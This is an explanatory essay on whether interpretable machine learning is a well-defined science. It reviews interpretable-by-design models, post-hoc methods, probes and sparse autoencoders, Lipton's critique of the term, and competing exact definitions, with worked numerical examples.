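# Is Interpretable Machine Learning a Well-Defined Science, or an Umbrella Term?

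## Trained models, the methods for interpreting them, and the dispute

Interpretable machine learning is the study of methods that help people understand trained models. A trained model is a rule that a computer program has fitted to examples. It turns inputs, such as a patient's age and test results, into an output, such as an estimated risk of death. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on examples outside the training data, but a model can score well by relying on patterns that are a poor basis for decisions. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts a case in which a model assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given those patients less care.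 Such cases are one reason people want to know what a model has learned as well as how accurate it is.

### Models as functions

Mathematically, a trained model is a function that assigns an output to every possible combination of inputs. Suppose a bank's model takes ten yes/no inputs (whether the applicant owns a home, has missed a payment, and so on) and returns a credit score. A complete description of its behaviour is a table with one row for each combination of answers. Each additional input doubles the number of combinations, so ten inputs give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows. Without some knowledge of the model's form, no row can be inferred from the others, so the full description takes 1,024 separate numbers. A function that needs so many numbers is high-dimensional. Twenty yes/no inputs give 1,048,576 rows, and for a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the number of rows has 237 digits.

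Instead of such a table, a computer stores the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and a recipe for combining them with the inputs. In a neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of simple arithmetic, the recipe is exact and complete but nearly useless to a reader. The statistician Christoph Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his online textbook, that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications. Someone can therefore have every parameter of a model and be unable to explain why it turned down a particular applicant. Some researchers respond by keeping the recipe short enough to read, while others leave the model as it is and compute something shorter from it.

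### Models that are interpretable by design

A model is interpretable by design if its developers restrict its form so that people can read it directly. A standard example is a short decision tree, which makes a prediction by applying a few yes/no tests in sequence.

A linear model is a weighted sum of its inputs:

$$f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_px_p$$

A linear model is sparse if most of its weights are zero, so that only a few inputs count. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, mention a common way to make a model sparse, the LASSO, a fitting procedure that shrinks the weights until many of them are zero. For the bank's ten inputs, a linear model needs at most eleven numbers instead of 1,024, and a loan officer could work out a score on paper.

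A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

$$f(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

The effect of age, for example, can now rise, level off and fall again, and the reader inspects one graph per input. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg point out in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) that such a model shows directly how a prediction would change if an input changed. The curves do not show whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group once in use.

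Both kinds of model are short because they limit the relationships they can express. In their basic form, each input contributes separately, so neither can express that a missed payment matters only for applicants who also rent their home. A model can also have the right form and still be hard to read. Molnar and colleagues concede that this is true of linear models with hundreds of inputs and complex interaction terms, and of deep decision trees. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar would apply the phrase "entirely interpretable" only to very sparse regressions and very short trees, if to anything.

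### Post-hoc methods

Post-hoc methods interpret models that are already trained. Many are model-agnostic, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs and work for any type of model. These model-agnostic methods alter a sample of data, collect the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregate the results. Global methods describe how a model behaves on average over a dataset, whereas local methods explain a single prediction.

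Partial dependence is a global method that shows how a model's average prediction varies with one input. Molnar's chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* applies it to a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals. To compute the partial dependence at 20 degrees Celsius, the analyst sets the temperature to 20 degrees for every day in the data, leaves the other inputs unchanged, and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other temperatures produces a curve that rises until about 20 degrees, flattens, and dips slightly around 30.

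Permutation importance, also global, measures how much a model's accuracy depends on an input. The analyst shuffles that input's values among the cases, so that they no longer carry any information about the outcome, and records how much the error grows. The idea comes from random forests, models that average many decision trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it for any prediction model as a ratio:

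$$\text{model reliance} = \frac{\text{expected loss with the input scrambled}}{\text{expected loss with the input intact}}$$

A value of 2 means that scrambling the input doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the input. The value describes only one model, and Fisher and colleagues stress that another model that predicts about equally well may rely on quite different inputs.

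Shapley values are a local form of feature attribution, meaning that they explain a single prediction. Feature attribution methods are post-hoc methods that give each input a share of the credit. In Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values*, a model prices an apartment at €300,000 when the average prediction is €310,000. The €10,000 difference could be explained by a nearby park that adds €30,000, a floor area that adds €10,000, a second-floor location that adds nothing, and a ban on cats that takes away €50,000. To compute such shares, the method adds the apartment's features one at a time in random order, using values from randomly drawn apartments for the features not yet added. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when it is added. The number of possible feature combinations doubles with each additional feature, so in practice analysts rely on samples. Lundberg and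 Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing attribution methods share the same additive form, and proposed SHAP, a version of Shapley values, as their common measure.

Counterfactual explanations are also local, but they describe a change that would have led to a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that would have been enough. This gives the applicant something to act on or contest, without requiring an explanation of the model's internal logic.

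The border between the two families is not sharp. For a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value of an input is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Here the post-hoc method returns what a reader could work out from the weights.

### Looking inside neural networks

Other post-hoc methods examine a model's internals. When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out a neural network's internal computations, and much of the data it uses consists of activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can start with a human concept and search the network for something that corresponds to it, or they can split the network into parts and then ask what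 each part does.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes as a way to study the layers between a network's input and output. The researcher first chooses a concept, defined as a property that is known for each example, then records the activations of one layer and trains a simple classifier to predict the property from them. *LPASS* (2025), which deals with language models that look for security flaws in code, gives the number of lines in a piece of code as an example of such a property. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the layer carries the information in an accessible form. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations, so the network may not use that information.

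Sparse autoencoders belong to the other approach. The obvious parts to study would be individual neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. In symbols, it approximates a list of activations *h* by

$$\hat{h} = b + Dz$$

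where the columns of *D* are the dictionary's items, *b* is a constant, and *z* records how much of each item to use. Training rewards a close match between *h* and its approximation, and it also rewards a *z* with few entries other than zero. Researchers then look at which inputs activate an item and give it a label, such as "text in French".

A plausible label is weak evidence about the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that the studies need to distinguish several claims. A label may correctly predict when an item becomes active, and the item may be useful for steering the network's output, even if the network does not use the item as the label suggests. Whether the network does so is a question of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does.

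### A short history and two names

Linear regression is the oldest of these techniques and much older than the field. Legendre and Gauss worked with it at the beginning of the nineteenth century, according to the *Introduction* of Molnar's textbook. Statisticians have long kept their models simple so they could draw conclusions from the coefficients. Researchers have studied how to learn decision rules and trees from data since the middle of the twentieth century. Most machine learning researchers instead chose flexible models for their predictive accuracy. Interpretability remained a side interest, though random forests came with a built-in measure of feature importance in 2001.

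Molnar and colleagues date the field's rapid growth to around 2015, a few years after a deep neural network won the ImageNet image recognition competition. They base this on the number of papers and Google searches that use the terms "interpretable machine learning" and "explainable AI". According to Sharkey and colleagues, early work mostly built models that were readable from the start. Larger networks then led people to ask why a model had reached a particular decision. Systems such as the language model GPT-3 raised the broader question of how a network solves a whole class of problems, and mechanistic interpretability grew out of that question.

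Molnar and colleagues treat "interpretable machine learning" and "explainable AI" as names for the same field, which includes both readable models and post-hoc methods. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) instead presents models that are interpretable by design as a rival paradigm to explainable AI, which it associates with post-hoc methods.

### The dispute

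The techniques described above produce weights, curves, ratios, shares of a price, hypothetical incomes and labelled dictionary items, and it is not obvious that one word should cover them all. Lipton argues that "interpretability" is ill-defined, and that claims about which models have it may therefore be "quasi-scientific". On this view, the field's scientific standing is doubtful until the word has a definition that people can use to check such claims. The opposing view is that the word works well enough as a loose label. Molnar, in the chapter *Interpretability*, calls interpretable machine learning "a useful umbrella term", and Bordt and colleagues say that the methods it covers all compute summaries of high-dimensional functions, much as a mean or a median summarises a set of data. Both sides accept that no agreed definition exists, and Molnar and colleagues list this among the field's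 open challenges. The two sides disagree about how much the lack of a definition harms a science.

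## The criticism that interpretability has no agreed definition

Critics who object that "interpretability" has no agreed definition usually want to show more than that a word is unclear. Their argument has three premises:

1. Researchers share no definition of interpretability.
2. Without a shared definition, nobody can say whether a method has succeeded in making a model interpretable.
3. A field that cannot say whether its methods succeed makes claims that are not scientific.

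Together, the premises imply that the claims of interpretable machine learning are not scientific. Evidence about how researchers use the word can establish only the first. The other two depend on what it takes to test a method, and a critic has to argue for them separately.

### Lipton's dilemma

Lipton observed that papers regularly described models as interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agrees on a definition that nobody has written down, or the term is ill-defined and claims about the interpretability of models "may exhibit a quasi-scientific character". After reviewing the literature, he concluded that the term is ill-defined, because papers gave different reasons for wanting interpretability and attributed it to different properties. He removed the word "may" from the version of the article published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2018.

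"Quasi-scientific" seems to mean that a claim looks like a technical finding although nobody has settled what would make it true. Readers know how to check a paper's claim that a model is 94% accurate, but not a claim that it is interpretable, unless the paper also says what a person should be able to do with the model.

The dilemma omits the possibility that a word has several meanings, each of them clear. A paper that states which meaning it uses can make a precise claim, even if other papers use the word differently. Lipton himself comes close to this view when he concludes that interpretability is several distinct ideas. His criticism therefore applies only to papers that leave the meaning open.

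### The aims behind the word

Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when a model's score on test data leaves out something they care about. A company that automates its hiring wants productive employees, but it also wants ethical and legal decisions, and nobody knows how to write ethics as a function for a computer to maximise. He found five such aims in the literature: trust, causality, transfer to new conditions, informativeness and fair decisions.

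Trust is itself ambiguous. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, test results provide it and interpretation adds nothing. It can also mean willingness to give up control to the model, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. A model that makes mistakes only where people also make them can replace people without an expected increase in errors, but one that fails on cases people find easy still needs supervision.

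Researchers studying causes want to use models to generate hypotheses they can test, but models are trained only to find associations. Transfer means that a model keeps working when conditions change, as they would have for the asthma patients once a hospital acted on the model's predictions. Sometimes people change the conditions on purpose. For example, credit scores depend partly on a borrower's debt ratio, which the borrower can improve by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount.

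An interpretation is informative if it helps someone make a decision, even if it does not reveal how the model works. For example, a doctor may benefit from seeing past cases similar to the patient's. When courts use models to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, people worry about fairness because accuracy figures offer little assurance that the predictions do not discriminate by race.

One method can serve some of these aims and fail the others. The similar cases that help the doctor are not evidence of what causes the disease, and a patient cannot learn from them how to contest a decision. The claim that one model is "more interpretable" than another is therefore incomplete without a stated purpose.

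### Levels of transparency, and the case of linear models

The properties that papers offer as the source of interpretability vary as much as the aims. Lipton divides them into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else a model can tell its users. He then distinguishes three levels of transparency:

- **Simulatability** applies to the whole model. A person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
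- **Decomposability** applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- **Algorithmic transparency** applies to the training procedure. For example, someone can prove that training will arrive at a single solution.

He uses these distinctions to challenge the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, because their training procedure is well understood. But with enough inputs they are no longer simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very large linear model.

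Deep networks can also be more decomposable than linear models. They usually take raw or lightly processed inputs that a reader can understand, such as a patient's recorded temperature. To reach similar accuracy, linear models often need inputs that an expert has constructed from the raw data through elaborate transformations. Lipton and co-authors found that, on clinical records, linear models performed nearly as well as recurrent networks, a kind of neural network for sequences, only when they were made less decomposable.

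Even a simple model's weights can be misread, as Lipton shows with a model of flu risk in which the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes inputs such as old age. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 old people and 100 of 1,000 young people are vaccinated, and that vaccination halves the risk in both groups, from 20% to 10% among the old and from 4% to 2% among the young. Then 92 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 56 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A linear model without age would give vaccination a positive weight, and one with age would give it a negative weight. Both models are short enough to read, but a reader who takes the weight in the first as the effect of the vaccine will wrongly conclude that vaccination raises the risk of flu.

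Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, applied the same reasoning to people. A linear model is interpretable in the sense that it is simple, but it does not explain what its predictions depend on in the real world. People can give reasons for what they do by drawing on their knowledge of the world, but nobody can write down their parameters. Whether people are more interpretable than linear models therefore depends on which sense of "interpretable" is meant.

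### Whether researchers share a definition

Lipton's evidence is a decade old, but newer work supports the same conclusion. An appendix by Zschech and colleagues lists definitions from 13 works, and some of the definitions are almost identical. Doshi-Velez and Kim, Guidotti and colleagues, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues all define interpretability as an ability to explain something, or to give its meaning, in terms a human can understand. Miller and Molnar both define it as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision.

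Other entries in the table conflict. Broniatowski uses "explanation" for an account of the mechanism that produced an output, and "interpretation" for relating the output to the user's goals. Burkart and Huber say that "interpretability" usually means understanding how the model works as a whole, and that "explainability" often applies to models that are themselves incomprehensible. A description of a network's mechanism would therefore be an explanation for Broniatowski, but Burkart and Huber would connect it with interpretability.

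The works also disagree about whether interpretability is a property of the model alone. Berente and colleagues hold that a model can be interpretable to one person but perhaps not to another. Meske and colleagues suggest that interpretability may be a passive characteristic of the model. Rudin holds that no all-purpose definition is possible because what counts as interpretable depends on the domain. Zschech and colleagues selected these works, so the table shows that the conflicts exist but not how common each view is.

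Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked 15 experts in natural language processing to define "explainability" and "interpretability" and to say whether the two differ. Seven treated the words as interchangeable, and the other eight drew a distinction. The interviews, reported in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, took place between December 2023 and September 2024. Ten of the interviewees worked in industry and five at universities. The researchers had contacted 94 experts, of whom 14 expressed interest, and found the fifteenth interviewee through a referral.

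The participants partly agreed. Ten of the 15 connected explainability with accounts of a model's outputs, and ten connected interpretability with understanding the model itself, including its internals. Seven had called the words interchangeable, so at least two of those seven must also have associated interpretability with the model's internals. Practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than researchers. The proportions are only a rough guide because the study had just 15 volunteers from one branch of the field, and Dhaini and colleagues advise against generalising from them.

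*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) examines a much larger sample of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. The researchers had a language model answer 20 yes/no questions about what each paper claimed. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% claimed to contain a formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability. The researchers checked the model by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and agreed with it on 88%. An error rate of about 12% is as large as the 11% figure itself, so the exact figure deserves little weight, although formal definitions are clearly uncommon. A paper can also state its goal precisely without mathematically defining interpretability or explainability.

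Recent authors still have to choose their own terms. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) offers a glossary of provisional definitions and leaves the wider disputes open, while *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) says that even the requirements and metrics of explainability have become overloaded. *GFGE* (2026) replaces the single notion with five capacities: understanding the data, understanding the model, accounting for a result, extracting information after training, and understanding the explanation itself. Sharkey and colleagues also list the definition of interpretability among the questions that need better answers.

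The first premise is therefore well supported. Researchers do not agree on one definition, but a few ideas recur, and many researchers distinguish understanding a model from explaining one of its outputs.

### Whether anyone can tell that a method has succeeded

The main argument for the second premise is a contrast that Molnar and colleagues draw between prediction and explanation. To measure how well a model predicts, an analyst compares its predictions with known outcomes:

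$$\text{prediction error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

Here $y_i$ is the true outcome for case $i$, $f(x_i)$ is the prediction, and $L$ is the penalty for the difference. A bank can compute this error because it eventually learns which borrowers repaid their loans. A matching score for a method that explains predictions would be

$$\text{explanation error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(e_i^{*}, e_i)$$

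where $e_i$ is the explanation that the method gives, $e_i^{*}$ is the correct explanation, and $d$ measures the distance between them. Analysts have no list of correct explanations to put in the place of $e_i^{*}$. Molnar and colleagues report that researchers instead measure separate aspects of interpretability, such as sparsity or how closely an explanation approximates the model.

In the 2018 version of his article, Lipton makes a similar complaint about explanations in words or pictures. Researchers had discussed what form these explanations should take and sometimes asked people which they preferred, but had no rigorous standard for judging whether an explanation was correct.

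Without such a standard, analysts may not know how to choose a method's settings. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, explains a prediction by fitting a sparse linear model to the original model's outputs near one input. The user has to decide what counts as near. In a simplified version, suppose that the output depends on a single input as $f(x) = x^3 - x$, and that an analyst wants a straight-line explanation at $x = 0$. The line that best fits the outputs between $-h$ and $h$, by least squares, has the slope

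$$\frac{3h^2}{5} - 1$$

The slope is −0.85 for $h = 0.5$ and 1.4 for $h = 2$, so the first explanation is that a higher input lowers the output, and the second is that it raises it. Each line is the best fit for its own interval, but the mathematics does not determine which interval the analyst should use. Moshkovitz and colleagues make the same point about sparse autoencoders, whose users must choose a degree of sparsity without an account of how that choice affects what the result means.

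Users notice the problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods, and 15 (44%) said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight had assumed they were because the results matched their expectations. Even so, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found enthusiasm among people who misunderstood the explanations.

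Some explanations can be tested without a shared definition of interpretability. Suppose an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Anyone with access to the model can enter the higher income and see whether the decision changes. If it does not, the explanation is false. Because counterfactual explanations like this one answer an exact question about the model, Moshkovitz and colleagues cite them as a method with a well-specified objective. They add that a correct counterfactual may still be useless, such as one showing that the applicant would have received the loan at a different age.

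An exact question is harder to state than the loan example suggests, because an explanation can be faithful to the model or to the part of the world that the model describes. Suppose a bank's model uses age and years of employment. Permutation importance shuffles one independently of the other, so it produces 20-year-olds who have worked for 30 years. This is acceptable if an auditor wants to know how the function responds to its inputs. An economist who wants to know why people default should vary age only in ways that are realistic given the other inputs, and may get a different ranking of the inputs. Supporters of each kind of measure have accused the other side of error, although the two sides were answering different questions.

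An explanation also needs an error rate. A test supports a claim such as "this model relies on age" only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. Analysts therefore need to know how often a method reports an absent effect and how often it misses a real one. Molnar and colleagues noted in 2020 that many methods, including permutation importance and Shapley values, did not quantify the uncertainty of their results, although work on this had begun.

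Another difficulty is that most methods produce one fixed explanation, whereas explaining something to a person often takes a conversation. When a model diagnoses a rare disease, the doctor may want to know about biological mechanisms while the patient wants to know what to do next, and either may ask follow-up questions. A single score for the method's output would not measure whether the conversation left them better informed.

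The second premise is too strong. Researchers can test a method without agreeing on what "interpretability" means, provided they state what the method is supposed to reveal, about what, and for whom. Many do not, and the critics are right that nobody can then say whether the method worked. Splitting the term into separate definitions is not enough either. *GFGE* says that its five definitions guarantee neither fidelity nor benefit to users, which must be evaluated separately.

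### Whether the claims are unscientific

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability research can't be assumed to mature as deep learning did, even though deep learning also advanced through improvised methods and its theory is still incomplete. Deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictive performance rose and researchers could compare results on common benchmarks, while explainability research has no equivalent. This is a serious reason to doubt that results in the field accumulate, but researchers who lack a good way to rank their methods can still make individual claims that evidence could refute.

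In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge claims about models by whether they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In one of their examples, a model translates English into Spanish, and a single neuron makes it choose the masculine article. In the training examples all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first reading would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Researchers can distinguish between the readings by using sentences about female doctors or about men who are not doctors. This test could show either reading to be false, and it does not depend on how "interpretability" is defined.

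Real claims of this kind have failed. Lee and colleagues describe a feature that researchers had linked to a language model's refusal of requests. The researchers had identified it from chat-formatted text, and it did not generalise to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues also report that interventions on such features often affect several behaviours at once, or work on one input but not on a similar one. These results count against the methods, but they also show that the claims were tested against evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the whole field is unscientific.

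Much published work falls short of this standard. A 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues, quoted by Moshkovitz and colleagues, found that one in three papers relied only on anecdotal evidence. Lee and colleagues repeat Leavitt and Morcos's criticism that heatmaps and similar pictures often build intuition without a falsifiable claim. The third premise is therefore plausible for papers that offer an attractive picture and no test. To extend it to the whole field, a critic would have to show that such papers are typical and that the lack of a definition is to blame. The critic would also have to answer the objection that established sciences manage without exact definitions of their central terms.

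### Separating the senses or doing without the word

The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes a stronger version of the criticism in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related words lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms, and that this is difficult to fix. To judge whether a technical property such as sparsity captures interpretability, we would need an adequate account of the concept to compare it with, and there is none. Defenders of exact definitions would answer that they can stipulate a meaning for a stated purpose and judge it by how well it serves that purpose.

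Krishnan argues that part of the confusion comes from conflating causes with justifications. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with a person who, when asked for their reasons, describes how their neurons fire. The description may be true, but the listener still does not know whether the person had a good reason. Likewise, a complete account of how a network came to refuse a loan might not establish whether the refusal was justified.

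Krishnan's second argument is that the concept is often unnecessary. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified or non-discriminatory decisions, which they may be able to pursue directly. She argues that researchers who treat interpretability as the problem overlook solutions that involve no interpretation. The blog post *EIS II* illustrates this with a parable about an image classifier that confuses people and gorillas. After one attempted fix, based on an imperfect hypothesis, the model classifies many gorillas as humans. An engineer who knows nothing about neural networks then looks at the training data, notices that it contains very few Black people, and suggests retraining on more representative data, which mostly solves the problem.

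Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge related complaints from several critics that interpretability researchers have not compared their tools with other approaches and have judged them by their own standards. It is fair to ask for such comparisons whenever a method is supposed to serve a practical aim. If better data repairs a model more reliably than analyzing its neurons does, a developer has no reason to prefer the analysis.

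Direct methods work best, however, when people can measure the aim and know which faults to look for. Lipton's account of why people want interpretability begins with aims that they cannot yet express as a function. In the pneumonia case, an analyst who suspected a problem with asthma could have compared the predicted risks of patients with and without it. But nobody suspects every fault in advance, and reading a model is one way to find the others. Krishnan's argument is convincing for well-specified aims, such as equal approval rates between groups, but weaker for finding unknown errors. She limits it herself by asking for discussion in terms of the underlying aims "where possible", and Pedeferri quotes her statement that the paper makes no decisive case for abandoning the concepts.

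Lipton did not recommend abandoning the work either. In his 2017 paper, he described a field with a "surfeit of hammers, and no agreed-upon nails". He proposed asking the doctors, lenders and others who demand interpretability what they want, and then deciding which of those wishes a model can satisfy. In the published version of his earlier article, he wrote that the distinct ideas "must be disentangled before any progress can be made". That is too strong, because counterfactual explanations have an exact test whether or not the rest of the field agrees on its terms.

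His more modest practical rule is that anyone who asserts that a model is interpretable should fix a specific definition. Authors who claim a form of transparency can then demonstrate it directly, and those who offer a post-hoc method should state its objective and give evidence that the method achieves it. Under this rule, a bank that calls its scoring model interpretable might specify that a loan officer can work out any applicant's score by hand in five minutes. It could test that claim by giving some loan officers the model and a set of applications.

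## Proposed exact definitions, tested on hard cases

Lipton's practical rule is that anyone who calls a model interpretable should settle on a definition, but the rule does not specify which one. The main proposed definitions differ in what a researcher would have to measure to apply them.

### Understanding the cause of a decision

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, Miller (2017) adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Interpretability then comes in degrees and depends on the observer. The decision is the model's output, so its cause lies in the model, not in the world. In the pneumonia case, asthma caused the model to predict a lower risk, although asthma does not make pneumonia safer.

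To measure this, a researcher needs an account of what a cause is, and Miller describes several. On a simple counterfactual account, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. On a probabilistic account, C caused E if C made E more likely. Miller thinks that AI researchers will find Halpern and Pearl's account most useful, and summarises it in three conditions:

1. The cause and the event both occurred.
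2. The event would not have occurred if the facts that make up the cause had been different.
3. The cause includes nothing irrelevant.

These accounts can disagree about a single decision. Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone who earns less than £40,000 or has missed a payment, and an applicant fails both tests. On the simple account, neither the low income nor the missed payment caused the refusal, because the model would have refused the applicant for either one alone. On the probabilistic account, each was a cause. By Miller's three conditions, the two together were the cause.

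The researcher also needs a test of understanding. One option is to ask people how the output would change if an input changed. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes an online study that also asked people to work out a model's output by hand. People did better at both tasks with decision trees and logistic regressions (linear models that output a probability) than with neural networks. The two tasks are meant as a minimum. A model isn't interpretable if people fail them, but passing them doesn't prove much understanding.

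Counting how many causes a person can name would be a poor test, because people who ask for an explanation usually want only a few. Miller imagines a program that classifies spiders and insects. A user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six. Miller's spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, but the answer is better without those details.

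*GFGE* defines interpretability more broadly. It counts events and accounts, as well as models, as interpretable to the extent that an observer gains "a meaningful understanding" from them. This is a working definition and doesn't provide a scale for measuring interpretability.

### Predicting the output

*Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) calls a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". This definition avoids the question of causes and is close to simulatability, one of the senses Lipton lists, but it adds two measurements, accuracy and time.

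Kim and colleagues tried the definition on a method that summarises a large set of images by selecting prototypes (typical examples) and criticisms (examples that the prototypes represent badly). Four people sorted photographs of animals into six groups, such as red fox and kit fox. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, and 56% with all the images. But they took 1.04 minutes per question with prototypes alone, compared with 1.37 minutes with both. The definition does not specify how to weigh this gain in speed against the loss in accuracy. Wittawat Jitkrittum (2017), who presented the paper to a journal club, questioned the small number of participants. The participants were also predicting the groups in a dataset, not the outputs of a trained model.

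In *Interpretability*, Molnar paraphrases the definition as the degree to which a person can consistently predict a model's result. His version turns a yes/no property into a matter of degree and drops the requirement of speed. Without that requirement, anyone with a model's parameters and enough time can predict its output by working through the calculations by hand.

People can predict a model's output without knowing its cause. A clerk may notice that the bank refuses almost everyone from one district and predict refusals well, although the model uses only income and the district happens to be poor. People can also predict an accurate model simply by knowing the right answers. Suppose that a model classifies X-rays as healthy or diseased with 95% accuracy, and that a radiologist who has never seen the model is right 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, the radiologist's own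 diagnosis matches the model's output in

$$0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.02 = 93.2\%$$

of cases. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) deals with this problem by comparing people's predictions with a baseline:

$$\text{usefulness of a method} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who studied its explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people who did not}}$$

For the radiologist, even perfect predictions would score only 1.07. A test is more informative if it includes many cases that the model gets wrong, because general knowledge does not help people predict those.

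Defining interpretability as people's ability to predict a model's output has the advantage that experiments can show when a method fails. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected more than 2,100 responses from people who predicted a model's output for new inputs or for altered versions of an input. On text, none of the explanation methods definitively improved both kinds of prediction.

### Extracting relevant knowledge

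*Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines interpretable machine learning as an activity, not a property of models. The first version defines it as using models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. The published version, whose wording Molnar borrows for his umbrella term, also covers relationships "learned by the model". The addition matters to an auditor, who wants to know what relationships a model has learned even if they are false.

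They judge an interpretation by three criteria:

- **Predictive accuracy** is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Analysts measure it on test data, and should check whether the errors are concentrated in one group.
- **Descriptive accuracy** is how well the interpretation captures the relationships that the model has learned.
- **Relevancy** is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem.

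The first two criteria, predictive and descriptive accuracy, separate a model's errors about the world from an interpretation's errors about the model. Murdoch and colleagues observe that developers often have to trade one against the other, since simple models are easier to describe correctly but may predict less well. Someone who audits a model for fairness may care more about descriptive accuracy.

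An interpretation can score high on both and still not be causal. In the flu model that leaves out age, the positive weight for vaccination correctly describes both the model and the data, but it does not measure the vaccine's effect. Murdoch and colleagues expect interpretable machine learning to describe mostly non-causal relationships, which researchers can then test with other methods.

Of the three criteria, only predictive accuracy has a standard measure. Murdoch and colleagues give no formula for descriptive accuracy, though *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* later proposed three formal versions of it for models that output probabilities. Relevancy is even harder to measure, because a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want something different from the same genetic model. A researcher could ask each of them to complete a task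 using the interpretation, but would need a different task for each.

### Reasoning to the same answer as the model

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) argues that current research on interpretable models is ill-posed, meaning that researchers have not specified their problem well enough to solve it. The paper's reasons are that the field has not agreed on a formal definition and that developers cannot work out from the existing definitions how to build an interpretable model. With Kim and colleagues' definition, for example, a developer can test a finished model but does not learn what to change if people fail the test.

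Their own definition compares a model with a person's reasoning. Let $m$ be the model, $h$ the user's way of getting from inputs to an answer, and $\tau$ a translation from the model's symbols into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input $x$,

$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x))$$

On the left, the user runs the model and translates its output. On the right, the user translates the input and works out the answer without the model. Barbiero and colleagues call the equality of the two results inference equivariance, and draw it as a diagram:

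$$\begin{array}{ccc} \text{model's input} & \xrightarrow{\;m\;} & \text{model's output} \\ {\scriptstyle\tau}\downarrow & & \downarrow{\scriptstyle\tau} \\ \text{input in user's terms} & \xrightarrow{\;h\;} & \text{answer in user's terms} \end{array}$$

Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes if both routes from the top left to the bottom right always give the same result.

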